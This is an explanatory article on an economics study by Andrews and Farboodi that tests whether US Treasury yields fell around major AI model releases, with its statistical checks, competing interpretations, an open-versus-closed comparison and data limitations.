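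To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and repeated the calculation for each. They also corrected for having tested many different bonds. The corrected p-value, roughly the chance of a result this extreme if releases had no effect, was 0.039 for a window of 15 trading days on either side of the release and 0.132 for one of 30 days. The result is fairly convincing for the shorter window but weak for the longer one. A stricter test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.150 for the same windows.

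They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13 releases) around the time of release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that forecasters seem to have taken as signs of faster progress, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.040, but showed no significant change around the other 13.

Yields did not rise around the 13 "slower" releases, which is awkward because bad news about AI should push yields up. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the chance of human-level AI before 2040 also rose around them, by half a percentage point on average.

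It is much less clear what investors had come to believe. In a simple economic model, the average release lowered investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual probability they gave to an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these reductions add up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi concede that the effects may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

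Other economists have offered explanations in which investors expect AI to raise growth. The gains may go mostly to people who own shares, while the households that buy safe bonds worry about their wages and save more. Or wealthy people may save much of their gains, partly in bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question the gloomy reading, arguing that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the cost of insuring against an American default should have changed around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern.

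Whether a release is open-weight or closed may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) builds on the first version of the study and finds that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open-weight ones. This difference may not hold up, because leading labs have made few open-weight releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, their overall results stayed similar.

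Thirty events is still a small sample, and leaving out certain combinations of two or three removes the statistical significance. GPT-4 and the first Claude were both released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the mood of the news, and the fall in yields around "faster" releases remained significant for longer-term bonds. But yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release. Rumours and early testers could explain that, but so could something unrelated to AI. Nvidia's shares and the wider stock market showed no lasting unusual movement around either group of releases, which is odd if investors were learning something important about AI.

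The study dates Google's Bard to February 6, 2023, when Google announced it, although the public couldn't use it until March. It includes o3-mini, a smaller model, but not the announcement or release of o3 itself, so its results can't show whether bond investors reacted to the December 2024 announcement of o3, which seems to have changed many forecasters' views.
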